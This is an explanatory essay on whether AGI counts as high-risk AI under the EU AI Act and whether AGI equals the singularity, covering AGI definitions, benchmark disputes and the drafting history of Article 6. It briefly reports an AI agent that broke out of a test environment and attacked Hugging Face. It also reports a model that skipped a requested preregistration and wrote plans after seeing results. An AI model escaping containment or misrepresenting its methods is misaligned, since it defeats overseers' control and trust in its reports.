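# Is AGI a high-risk category of AI, and is it the same thing as the technological singularity?

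## The terms and the two claims

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical change, usually driven by superhuman intelligence, becomes too fast or too alien for people to predict. People often make two claims about AGI. The first is that it belongs in the high-risk category of AI regardless of how it is used, and the second is that its arrival would be the singularity. People use the terms in both claims loosely.

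### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Narrow AI does one kind of task. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that "AGI" became popular around the turn of the century among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had narrowed their field too far. Narrow AI can still be powerful, and it can cause harm.

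General-purpose AI can do many different tasks. The Australian Government's summary of the *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) gives writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT does all of these. European law distinguishes the general-purpose *model*, the trained core that developers can build into many products, from the general-purpose *system*, a usable product built on such a model. For example, GPT-6 Astra is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

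*The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an essay published by the OECD, distinguishes two ways to build an AI system with a broad range of uses. A company can bundle many fixed-purpose programs into one package, or it can build a system that also handles tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. The developer can list everything the bundle does but not everything the second kind of system can do, which causes much of the difficulty in regulating general systems.

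AGI requires a standard of performance as well as this breadth. Any AGI would be general-purpose, but a general-purpose system can fall well short of AGI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave an example in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). He asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. A competent human assistant would not need that much supervision, and presumably neither would an AGI. This is only one anecdote, about a model that OpenAI had just superseded. How close the newest systems come to AGI depends on where one sets the threshold, and researchers disagree about that.

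Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive fields. Chess programs already beat every grandmaster easily. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in mathematics, engineering, law, persuasion and AI research.

### Self-improvement, explosion, singularity

AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability that a system has or lacks at a given time, while recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps to make the next. Suppose a system finds a way to train models with half the computing power. Its developer uses the freed computing power to train a better model, which then finds a further saving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as one system building a second, which builds a third, and applies the term both to a program that edits its own files and to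 one that builds an entirely new system.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, and that a growing AI share of the work does not prove that a loop exists. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports, citing Claude's developer Anthropic, that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its production codebase. But that work becomes recursive only if the code makes later versions of Claude better at improving their own successors. Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

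An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until AI far surpasses human ability in a short time. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

The step from a loop to an explosion needs an extra assumption, which a toy calculation makes visible. Let the first round of improvement add 10 points of ability on some scale, and let each later round add *r* times as much as the round before. With *r* = 0.5 the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. With *r* = 1.5, ten rounds add about 1,133 points and there is no ceiling. Both are recursive self-improvement. Only the case with growing gains looks like an explosion, and even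 then only if the rounds do not take longer and longer. Nobody knows the real value of *r*, or whether a single number could describe the process at all. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, thought the possibility serious enough to make it the title of a paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

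*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the end state. Not every source separates the terms this way. Shivam's explainer credits Good with describing the "singularity", although Good's phrase was "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the word, predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans and computers around 2045, dates that Quiroz-Gutierrez repeats in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

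### Two senses of "high-risk"

People usually call an activity high-risk if it is likely to cause harm or if the harm would be severe. Climbing without a rope is high-risk, and so is storing explosives in a block of flats, even if they will probably never go off.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines risk in a way close to this ordinary meaning. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The definition gives no rule for weighing one against the other, so it does not settle whether a remote chance of catastrophe outranks frequent small injuries.

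"High-risk AI system" is a legal status. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a system can qualify in two ways. It qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check before sale under listed EU legislation. Software for robot-assisted surgery is a typical case. A system also qualifies if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Some systems in Annex III are exempt because they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do only a narrow procedural task, but those that profile people are always high-risk.

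Whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. High-risk systems are subject to strict duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these apply from December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The legal sense and the everyday sense can come apart completely. Automated admissions software for a university may do nothing except rank applicants, yet it falls within the European Commission's high-risk examples for *Education and vocational training*. Compare the agent, running on two OpenAI models, that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Most people would call that high-risk without a second thought. But Article 6 contains no test of how capable or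 how general a system is, and no test of what it did in an incident. (The Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models under a separate heading, systemic risk.)

Many disputes switch between the everyday and legal senses of "high-risk" without anyone noticing. Someone argues that AGI could cause enormous harm, so it is high-risk, and so the duties on high-risk systems apply to it. The first step uses the everyday sense, but the second needs the legal one. The same confusion occurs in reverse when a company observes that its assistant is not on the legal list of high-risk uses and lets its customers conclude that the assistant is safe. The list records the uses that legislators chose to regulate, so absence from it is weak evidence that a system is harmless, especially if the system has no fixed use.

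### What each claim asserts

With the terms in place, the two claims are short:

1. A system's generality is reason enough to class it as high-risk.
2. AGI is the singularity.

Claim 1 says that generality is "reason enough" to class a system as high-risk, whatever its use. It applies even to a general system that its provider confines to suggesting recipes. Someone who wants to class a chat assistant as high-risk because employers screen job applicants with it is arguing from use, and the same argument would cover a narrow CV-sorter. The usual objection to claim 1 is that risk comes from context. The privacy professionals' association IAPP presented this as a practical difficulty in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), saying that the risks differ so much between scenarios that no "single risk bucket" fits general-purpose AI.

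Taken literally, claim 1 covers today's chat assistants as well as a future AGI, since both are general. Many people would accept the claim for AGI but hesitate to apply it to the assistants. That position is coherent, but it needs an account of what changes between the two, and the obvious answer is that AGI would be far more capable. Capability may well be a better ground for strict rules than generality, but it is a different one, and a narrow system could also be dangerous because of what it can do.

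Claim 2 is that AGI and the singularity are the same thing. If AGI arrived and caused a singularity a year later, claim 2 would be false, but the separate claim that AGI *leads to* a singularity would be true. The causal claim is more plausible, and it is the one with real arguments behind it. It also allows for the loop to stall or for somebody to stop it, which claim 2 does not. Shivam reports that people who use the older vocabulary usually treat AGI as a milestone that could precede the singularity.

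Neither claim entails the other. Claim 1 is about what regulators ought to do, while claim 2 is about what an event would amount to. A person can therefore hold any of four positions:

| Is generality enough for "high-risk"? | Is AGI the singularity? | The outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Each gain in generality brings a break in history closer, so strict duties have to bind developers before AGI exists, because afterwards nobody may be able to enforce them. |
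| Yes | No | AGI would be a hazardous technology in a world that otherwise carries on, and inspectors could license and monitor it year after year. |
| No | Yes | AGI would change everything, but a risk class designed for products is the wrong instrument for an event of that size. |
| No | No | AGI would be a very capable tool, as dangerous as the job someone gives it, and the rules should follow the job. |

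A person can consistently accept either claim and reject the other. To accept claim 1 and reject claim 2, they need only think that a human-level generalist could do serious damage, such as fraud on a vast scale, while history continues much as before. They can also accept claim 2 and reject claim 1, even though a singularity may sound like the largest risk there is, because claim 2 does not imply that a singularity would be bad, and some people deny that it would be. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and in the same interview he called the development of superintelligent AI "hugely positive". Someone who rejects both claims need not think that AGI is safe or a long way off.

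Both questions were under public discussion in 2026. On 19 May the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which cover general-purpose systems among others, and it took comments until 23 July. On 20 May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk declared the singularity on 22 July and Altman did the same three days later, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced AGI in March and again in September. Such statements may have legal consequences when a provider makes them about its own product. Under the Commission's draft, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The provider's promotional materials are part of the evidence.

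## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Researchers have defined AGI by the work a system can do, by how it compares with people across many tasks, by its scores on tests of human mental abilities, and by how efficiently it learns. A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Most people who say "AGI has arrived" don't specify which definition they are using, so their claim has no settled meaning.

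### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on military automation and the risks of new technology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), quotes his description of AGI systems as ones that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and would be usable in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

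Almost nobody noticed when Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence". In 2001 a group of researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with broad abilities. According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), they had rejected "Real AI" and were unhappy with "Synthetic Intelligence" when Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg had just finished his master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind. Around 2005, Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used the term first.

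The 2007 book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin described AGI as AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones it did not know about when it was built. This description does not compare AI with humans. A fairly modest system could meet it, which is one reason Musser can write in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

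Common definitions of AGI have dropped physical skills and now cover what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a generally intelligent machine to grease a car as well as read Shakespeare. A later test, often credited to Steve Wozniak of Apple, required a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

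The required level of ability also gradually rose. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Generality is separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions ranging from the psychologist Gary Marcus's, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", to one that requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

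### Economic work

OpenAI's Charter, its mission statement, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares the systems with people who are paid to do that work. A program that does excellent work but needs constant supervision would not qualify, because it is not highly autonomous.

This definition is attractive because it tracks something people care about for practical reasons. But the Charter does not specify whether "humans" means average workers or good ones, or whether "most" work means most occupations, hours or wages. It also does not exempt physical work, so on a literal reading a system that cannot nurse, build or drive still cannot do a large part of the economy's work. In practice, people usually discuss the definition as if it covered only office work.

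*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to economic measures in general because narrow products such as the iPhone have earned billions without being intelligent. This is a good objection to a profit threshold, but a weaker one to the Charter's definition, since no narrow product outperforms people at most kinds of work.

### Performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes grading AI systems by performance and classing them separately as narrow or general. The table gives the standard for each level, with the percentiles as given in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

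| Level | Performance required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | General: ChatGPT and Gemini, as of 2023–24 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Narrow: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | |

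A system counts as general only if it reaches the standard across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill. Level 2 matches what most people had previously meant by AGI.

Morris and her colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a tool under full human control, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. A system could therefore be an Expert AGI that acts only when someone tells it to. The Charter's definition, which requires AGI to be autonomous, would exclude such a system.

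The percentiles depend on a list of tasks, which the scheme does not supply. It also does not specify how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one or how to measure the skilled adults. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". The two-way split between narrow and general has also drawn criticism. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel replaced it with five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the two.

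### Human mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, define AGI as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by analyzing which test results correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

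| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories. When a conversation ends, a model like this keeps nothing from it unless other software feeds the text back in. Developers compensate with very long inputs and search tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they make a system look more complete than it is. Both models also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

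The total score can mislead, as its creators admit. A system could score 90 without being able to form lasting memories, and equal weighting is only one of many reasonable choices. The tests are in English and leave out six physical or sensory abilities that psychologists recognize in people, including smell, touch and bodily movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces all six back to the underlying theory.

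Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but not the same ten as Hendrycks and colleagues. Their list includes attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition as separate abilities, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across other headings. They also propose a different yardstick, the range of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They report large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody can yet fully assess a system on all ten abilities.

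### Efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects performance as the measure. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand. They now have equal skill, but on Chollet's account the quick learner is more intelligent. What each already knew has to count as well, because a chess master who takes up a variant of chess has a head start. Very roughly:

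intelligence = skill gained on unfamiliar tasks ÷ (prior knowledge + practice)

A language model may pass a law exam after training on more legal text than any lawyer could read in a lifetime, and under Chollet's ratio the size of that training counts against it. The ratio has no natural point at which a system becomes an AGI, so ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his benchmarks, adds one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Usefulness is not a criterion, so a system that had mastered every office job but was slow to learn anything new would not qualify.

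### GPT-6 Astra and the announcements of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), citing The New Stack, reports that when a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In another interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that "AGI has arrived", and Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* notes that he added in the same post that 400,000 GPUs, the chips Nvidia sells, were coming online next.

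Neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. The AGI Society, a body of researchers with its own conference and journal, objected to this a week later in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

The best evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

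The scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. Under the adapter, it stayed between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent from medium effort upwards. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent under the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

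The right score to use depends on the question. The Standard score is the fair basis for comparing models, and it shows a huge jump from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Many reports compare Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, but those scores come from two different tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made the case for the other approach in July. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

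Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, since that is what people use. But they recognize that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became smarter when handed a calculator. For ARC-AGI-3, using the adapter seems reasonable for measuring what Astra can do in a finished product. The 37-point gap is still informative because it indicates how heavily the result depends on software that compensates for poor memory.

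### Which definitions Astra meets

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said on OpenAI's launch page that Astra had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the benchmark's levels. Yet ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI and warned against treating a full score as proof of AGI. These positions are consistent because ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, while the benchmark covers one family of puzzles.

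| Definition | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Generality alone, at any level | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Emerging" | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Undecided: there is no agreed list of tasks |
| OpenAI's Charter | Undecided for computer work; no if physical work counts |
| Psychometric score of 100 | Undecided, probably no |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as a human learns it | Not shown beyond one benchmark |
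| Human-like reliability (Marcus) | No, according to Marcus |
| Better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill | No |

To judge Astra by the Charter, we would need a direct comparison with workers, which is missing. OpenAI has a benchmark of professional tasks called GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. It did report 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task, and the AGI Society lists 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These figures are the shares of set tasks that Astra completed, and they do not show whether it would beat the people who do such work for a living, let alone in most occupations.

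Whether Astra counts as AGI by the psychometric definition depends largely on memory. Huxiu reports that Astra invents its own notation to keep track of an unfamiliar game, but then discards it and cannot build on it in later tasks. If that is right, Astra may still score close to zero for storing long-term memories, in which case its total could not be much above 90, even with full marks everywhere else. This is a guess, because Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

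Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a test he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The test has ten very different tasks, and they had agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. A great strength of the test is that they set the pass mark before they knew the result.

For some of the older tests, including Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also cautioned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped formalize and check it.

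### Newer models in late 2026

Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 did not last. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's results list showed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list does not show which harness produced each figure, though it gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95 per cent rather than its Standard score. The benchmark can no longer separate the leading systems from each other, but it still separates them from the rest. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

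Claude Fable 5.2 also topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who tried the model before its release, concluded in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it was "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer.

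Mollick's examples explain the "almost". Fable found an unsolved question in the study of entrepreneurship, gathered the data and wrote a paper, which estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose about 17 per cent when the filing fee fell from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods in advance. It didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. When he asked it to rebuild a famously hard literature course as a website, the first version was accurate but dull, and Fable did not notice the dullness.

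These are failures to judge one's own work well. Burnell and colleagues call roughly this ability metacognition, and it is one of the areas where they found too few good tests. Mollick's trials were informal, and he did not check the paper, or the business plan he also commissioned, thoroughly enough to know whether they were sound. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought GPT-6.2 had become more intelligent but less useful, and he kept mostly using the older Claude Opus 5.5.

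### The argument that AGI is already here

Some researchers think this testing comes too late because AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that the language models of that time qualified, because they could do things their developers had not directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is a narrow task, but that doing it well requires so much knowledge of the world that users can ask the model for an open-ended range of things.

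The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors argued in Nature in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. Part of their case is that people hold machines to a standard no person meets, since we call people generally intelligent even though everyone makes mistakes and nobody is competent in every field.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies to this line of thought with a view close to Chollet's. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first; it would read far less than we do and learn much better. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, complained that it lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself, though faster.

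In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined a stylized version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found that it passes only under a definition based on task performance. It fails under *Levels of AGI*, the psychometric definition and the learning-efficiency definition. Under the economic definition, it remains open for lack of evidence that the systems replace labour. He did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his verdicts predate Astra. But he identifies a real weakness in the claim, which borrows the phrase "well-educated adult" from the psychometric definition without applying that definition's test.

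Chen and his co-authors are surely right that perfection is the wrong standard. No human has mastered every field, so a definition of AGI shouldn't require an AI to beat the smartest humans at everything. This is a weaker answer to the psychometric objection, which concerns abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering next week what they learned today.

### Why agreement weakens near the threshold

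Current AI systems meet some definitions of AGI and miss others. Earlier systems were weak enough to fail every definition, so people could use the term without choosing between them. Similarly, a five-year-old is not an adult by any test, but whether a seventeen-year-old is one depends on why one is asking, since they may be fully grown and allowed to drive but not to vote. Aguilera Briones remarks that *Levels of AGI*, the psychometric score and Chollet's measure are "not three estimates of one quantity" but three quantities.

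People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This encouraged people to think of intelligence as a single quantity, and it means one word can sum up a good deal about a person, though how much is disputed; the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists. Machine abilities do not correlate in the same way. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for forming memories, a profile that no human has and that the word "intelligent" was not made to describe.

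Definitions of AGI also differ because the people defining it have different interests. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary after every advance to keep machines on the other side, whereas the leading laboratories now try to erase it. Companies that sell AI or chips gain if AGI arrives early, while a well-known sceptic has a reputation staked on it arriving late. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once included an AGI trigger, so money has depended directly on what counts as AGI.

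Continued disagreement about whether Astra is AGI doesn't necessarily show that it isn't. Huxiu argues that it does, because the argument would stop if a system had really crossed the threshold. This assumes there is only one threshold, and Aguilera Briones gives a reason to doubt that, drawing on the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Gallie observed that some words both describe a thing and judge it, and that competent speakers keep disagreeing about such words however much evidence comes in. "Intelligence" seems to be one of them. Huxiu's inference does hold for a system that met every serious definition, because there would be little left to argue about. Until then, people will still disagree about whether to call a system AGI, even when a better benchmark score settles how well it does on that benchmark.

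### AGI and general-purpose AI

The law does not depend on that. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model must perform a wide range of tasks competently, but it does not have to reach a set percentile of human performance, act autonomously, learn efficiently or have lasting memory. "Competently" is vague in borderline cases, but the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clearly qualify. GPT-4 also qualifies, although it scored only 27 out of 100 on the psychometric definition of AGI.

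Astra's status as a general-purpose model therefore doesn't depend on whether Brockman is right about the AGI era. A law about AGI itself would be far harder to draft. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all of the term's definitions is "simply impossible". A legislator could choose one definition, but would then have to specify who runs the test and, given the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which harness they use.

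## General-purpose systems as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts systems by use, so it doesn't have to measure their intelligence. This works well for software with a single purpose, but chat assistants have many uses, and European lawmakers argued for three years about how to treat them. The debate is now about one paragraph of the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidance.

### The two routes and the duties

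Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk because of either its role in a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I or a use listed in Annex III. Chat assistants seldom qualify through a product, though one could if a factory connected it to a machine's emergency stop. In its reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the business software industry's lobby group, BSA, asks that a written statement in the contract or product documentation be enough to keep a general assistant from being classified as high-risk through a product.

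The eight areas of Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The annex lists specific uses within each area, so software does not become high-risk merely because a school or a police force runs it.

A system with a listed use can still be exempt from high-risk classification. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) sets out the four grounds for exemption in Article 6(3), any one of which is enough: the system does a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares an assessment that a person then properly reviews. The system must also not materially influence the outcome. In recruitment,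 a tool that puts CVs into a standard format or spots duplicates can qualify, while one that scores or ranks candidates typically cannot. A provider that relies on an exemption must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An organization that only uses the system is a *deployer* and has lighter duties. *General Purpose AI* (Muller, 2023) goes through the provider's duties in the draft Act article by article. The provider has to manage risks continuously, check its data for gaps and errors, write technical documentation and make the system able to keep logs. It also has to explain how the system works, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The system must also undergo a conformity check before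 sale. It therefore matters a great deal who the provider is, which is often the hardest question with general-purpose systems.

### Why intended purpose fits a general system badly

A firm that sells software for finding tumours in chest X-rays can state the software's intended purpose in one sentence. That purpose determines whether the software is high-risk and what accuracy means for it, so an inspector can test it on chest X-rays and count the tumours it misses. A chat assistant has no single purpose of this kind, and an inspector who measures how accurately it translates recipes learns nothing about how accurately it judges job applicants.

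Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the mismatch to the Act's origins in product-safety law. The Commission chose sector and intended use as its criteria in a February 2020 white paper, when the best-known controversies concerned statistical tools such as COMPAS, which had the clear purpose of scoring criminal defendants on how likely they were to reoffend. Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had no specific intended purpose, but the Commission kept its approach in the proposal of April 2021. They describe the later attempts to add general-purpose systems to the Act as fitting a square peg into a round hole.

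However, if a provider advertises an assistant for any office task, one could equally say that it intends every such task, including ranking job applicants, rather than none. The assistant would then be high-risk from the start unless the provider excluded some purposes, whereas a system with no intended purpose can never be high-risk by itself. Successive drafts of the Act moved back and forth between these two descriptions.

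### The Council's text of 2022

The 2021 proposal contained no rules on general-purpose AI. The Council, which represents the member states, explicitly took the "no purpose" view in its first amendments. Selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would count as the provider.

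By mid-2022 the Council had reversed this. Its final position, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), added a separate title on general-purpose AI and applied certain high-risk requirements to it. According to the passages Muller quotes, the requirements covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", and any mention of an intended purpose in those requirements was to be read as a *possible* use. This is the plainest version of the "every purpose" view, and the closest any of these texts came to treating generality as high-risk.

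Two provisions softened it. The requirements would have applied only after the Commission had held a consultation, carried out an impact assessment and worked out how to adapt them to general-purpose systems, and the member states would have kept the final say. The Council's June 2022 draft also exempted providers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions or accompanying information, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

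BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, objected that covering general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's risk-based approach and that the Commission's proposal had left it out. Muller, on the other side of the debate, complained that the Council's definition was too vague to work. It listed pattern detection as a typical function of general-purpose AI, although almost every AI system detects patterns.

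### OpenAI's white paper

OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that customers could use it in high-risk ways. It worried that the Council's draft would classify all of its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

OpenAI thought it already qualified for the exemption but objected to the clause about reasons to expect misuse. A provider that studies how people might misuse its product would lose the exemption if it found such reasons, so the clause discourages providers from looking. This was a good point, whatever the company's motives. OpenAI suggested replacing the clause with three conditions: the provider excludes high-risk uses, periodically assesses the possibility of misuse, and takes reasonable measures against the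 risks it finds.

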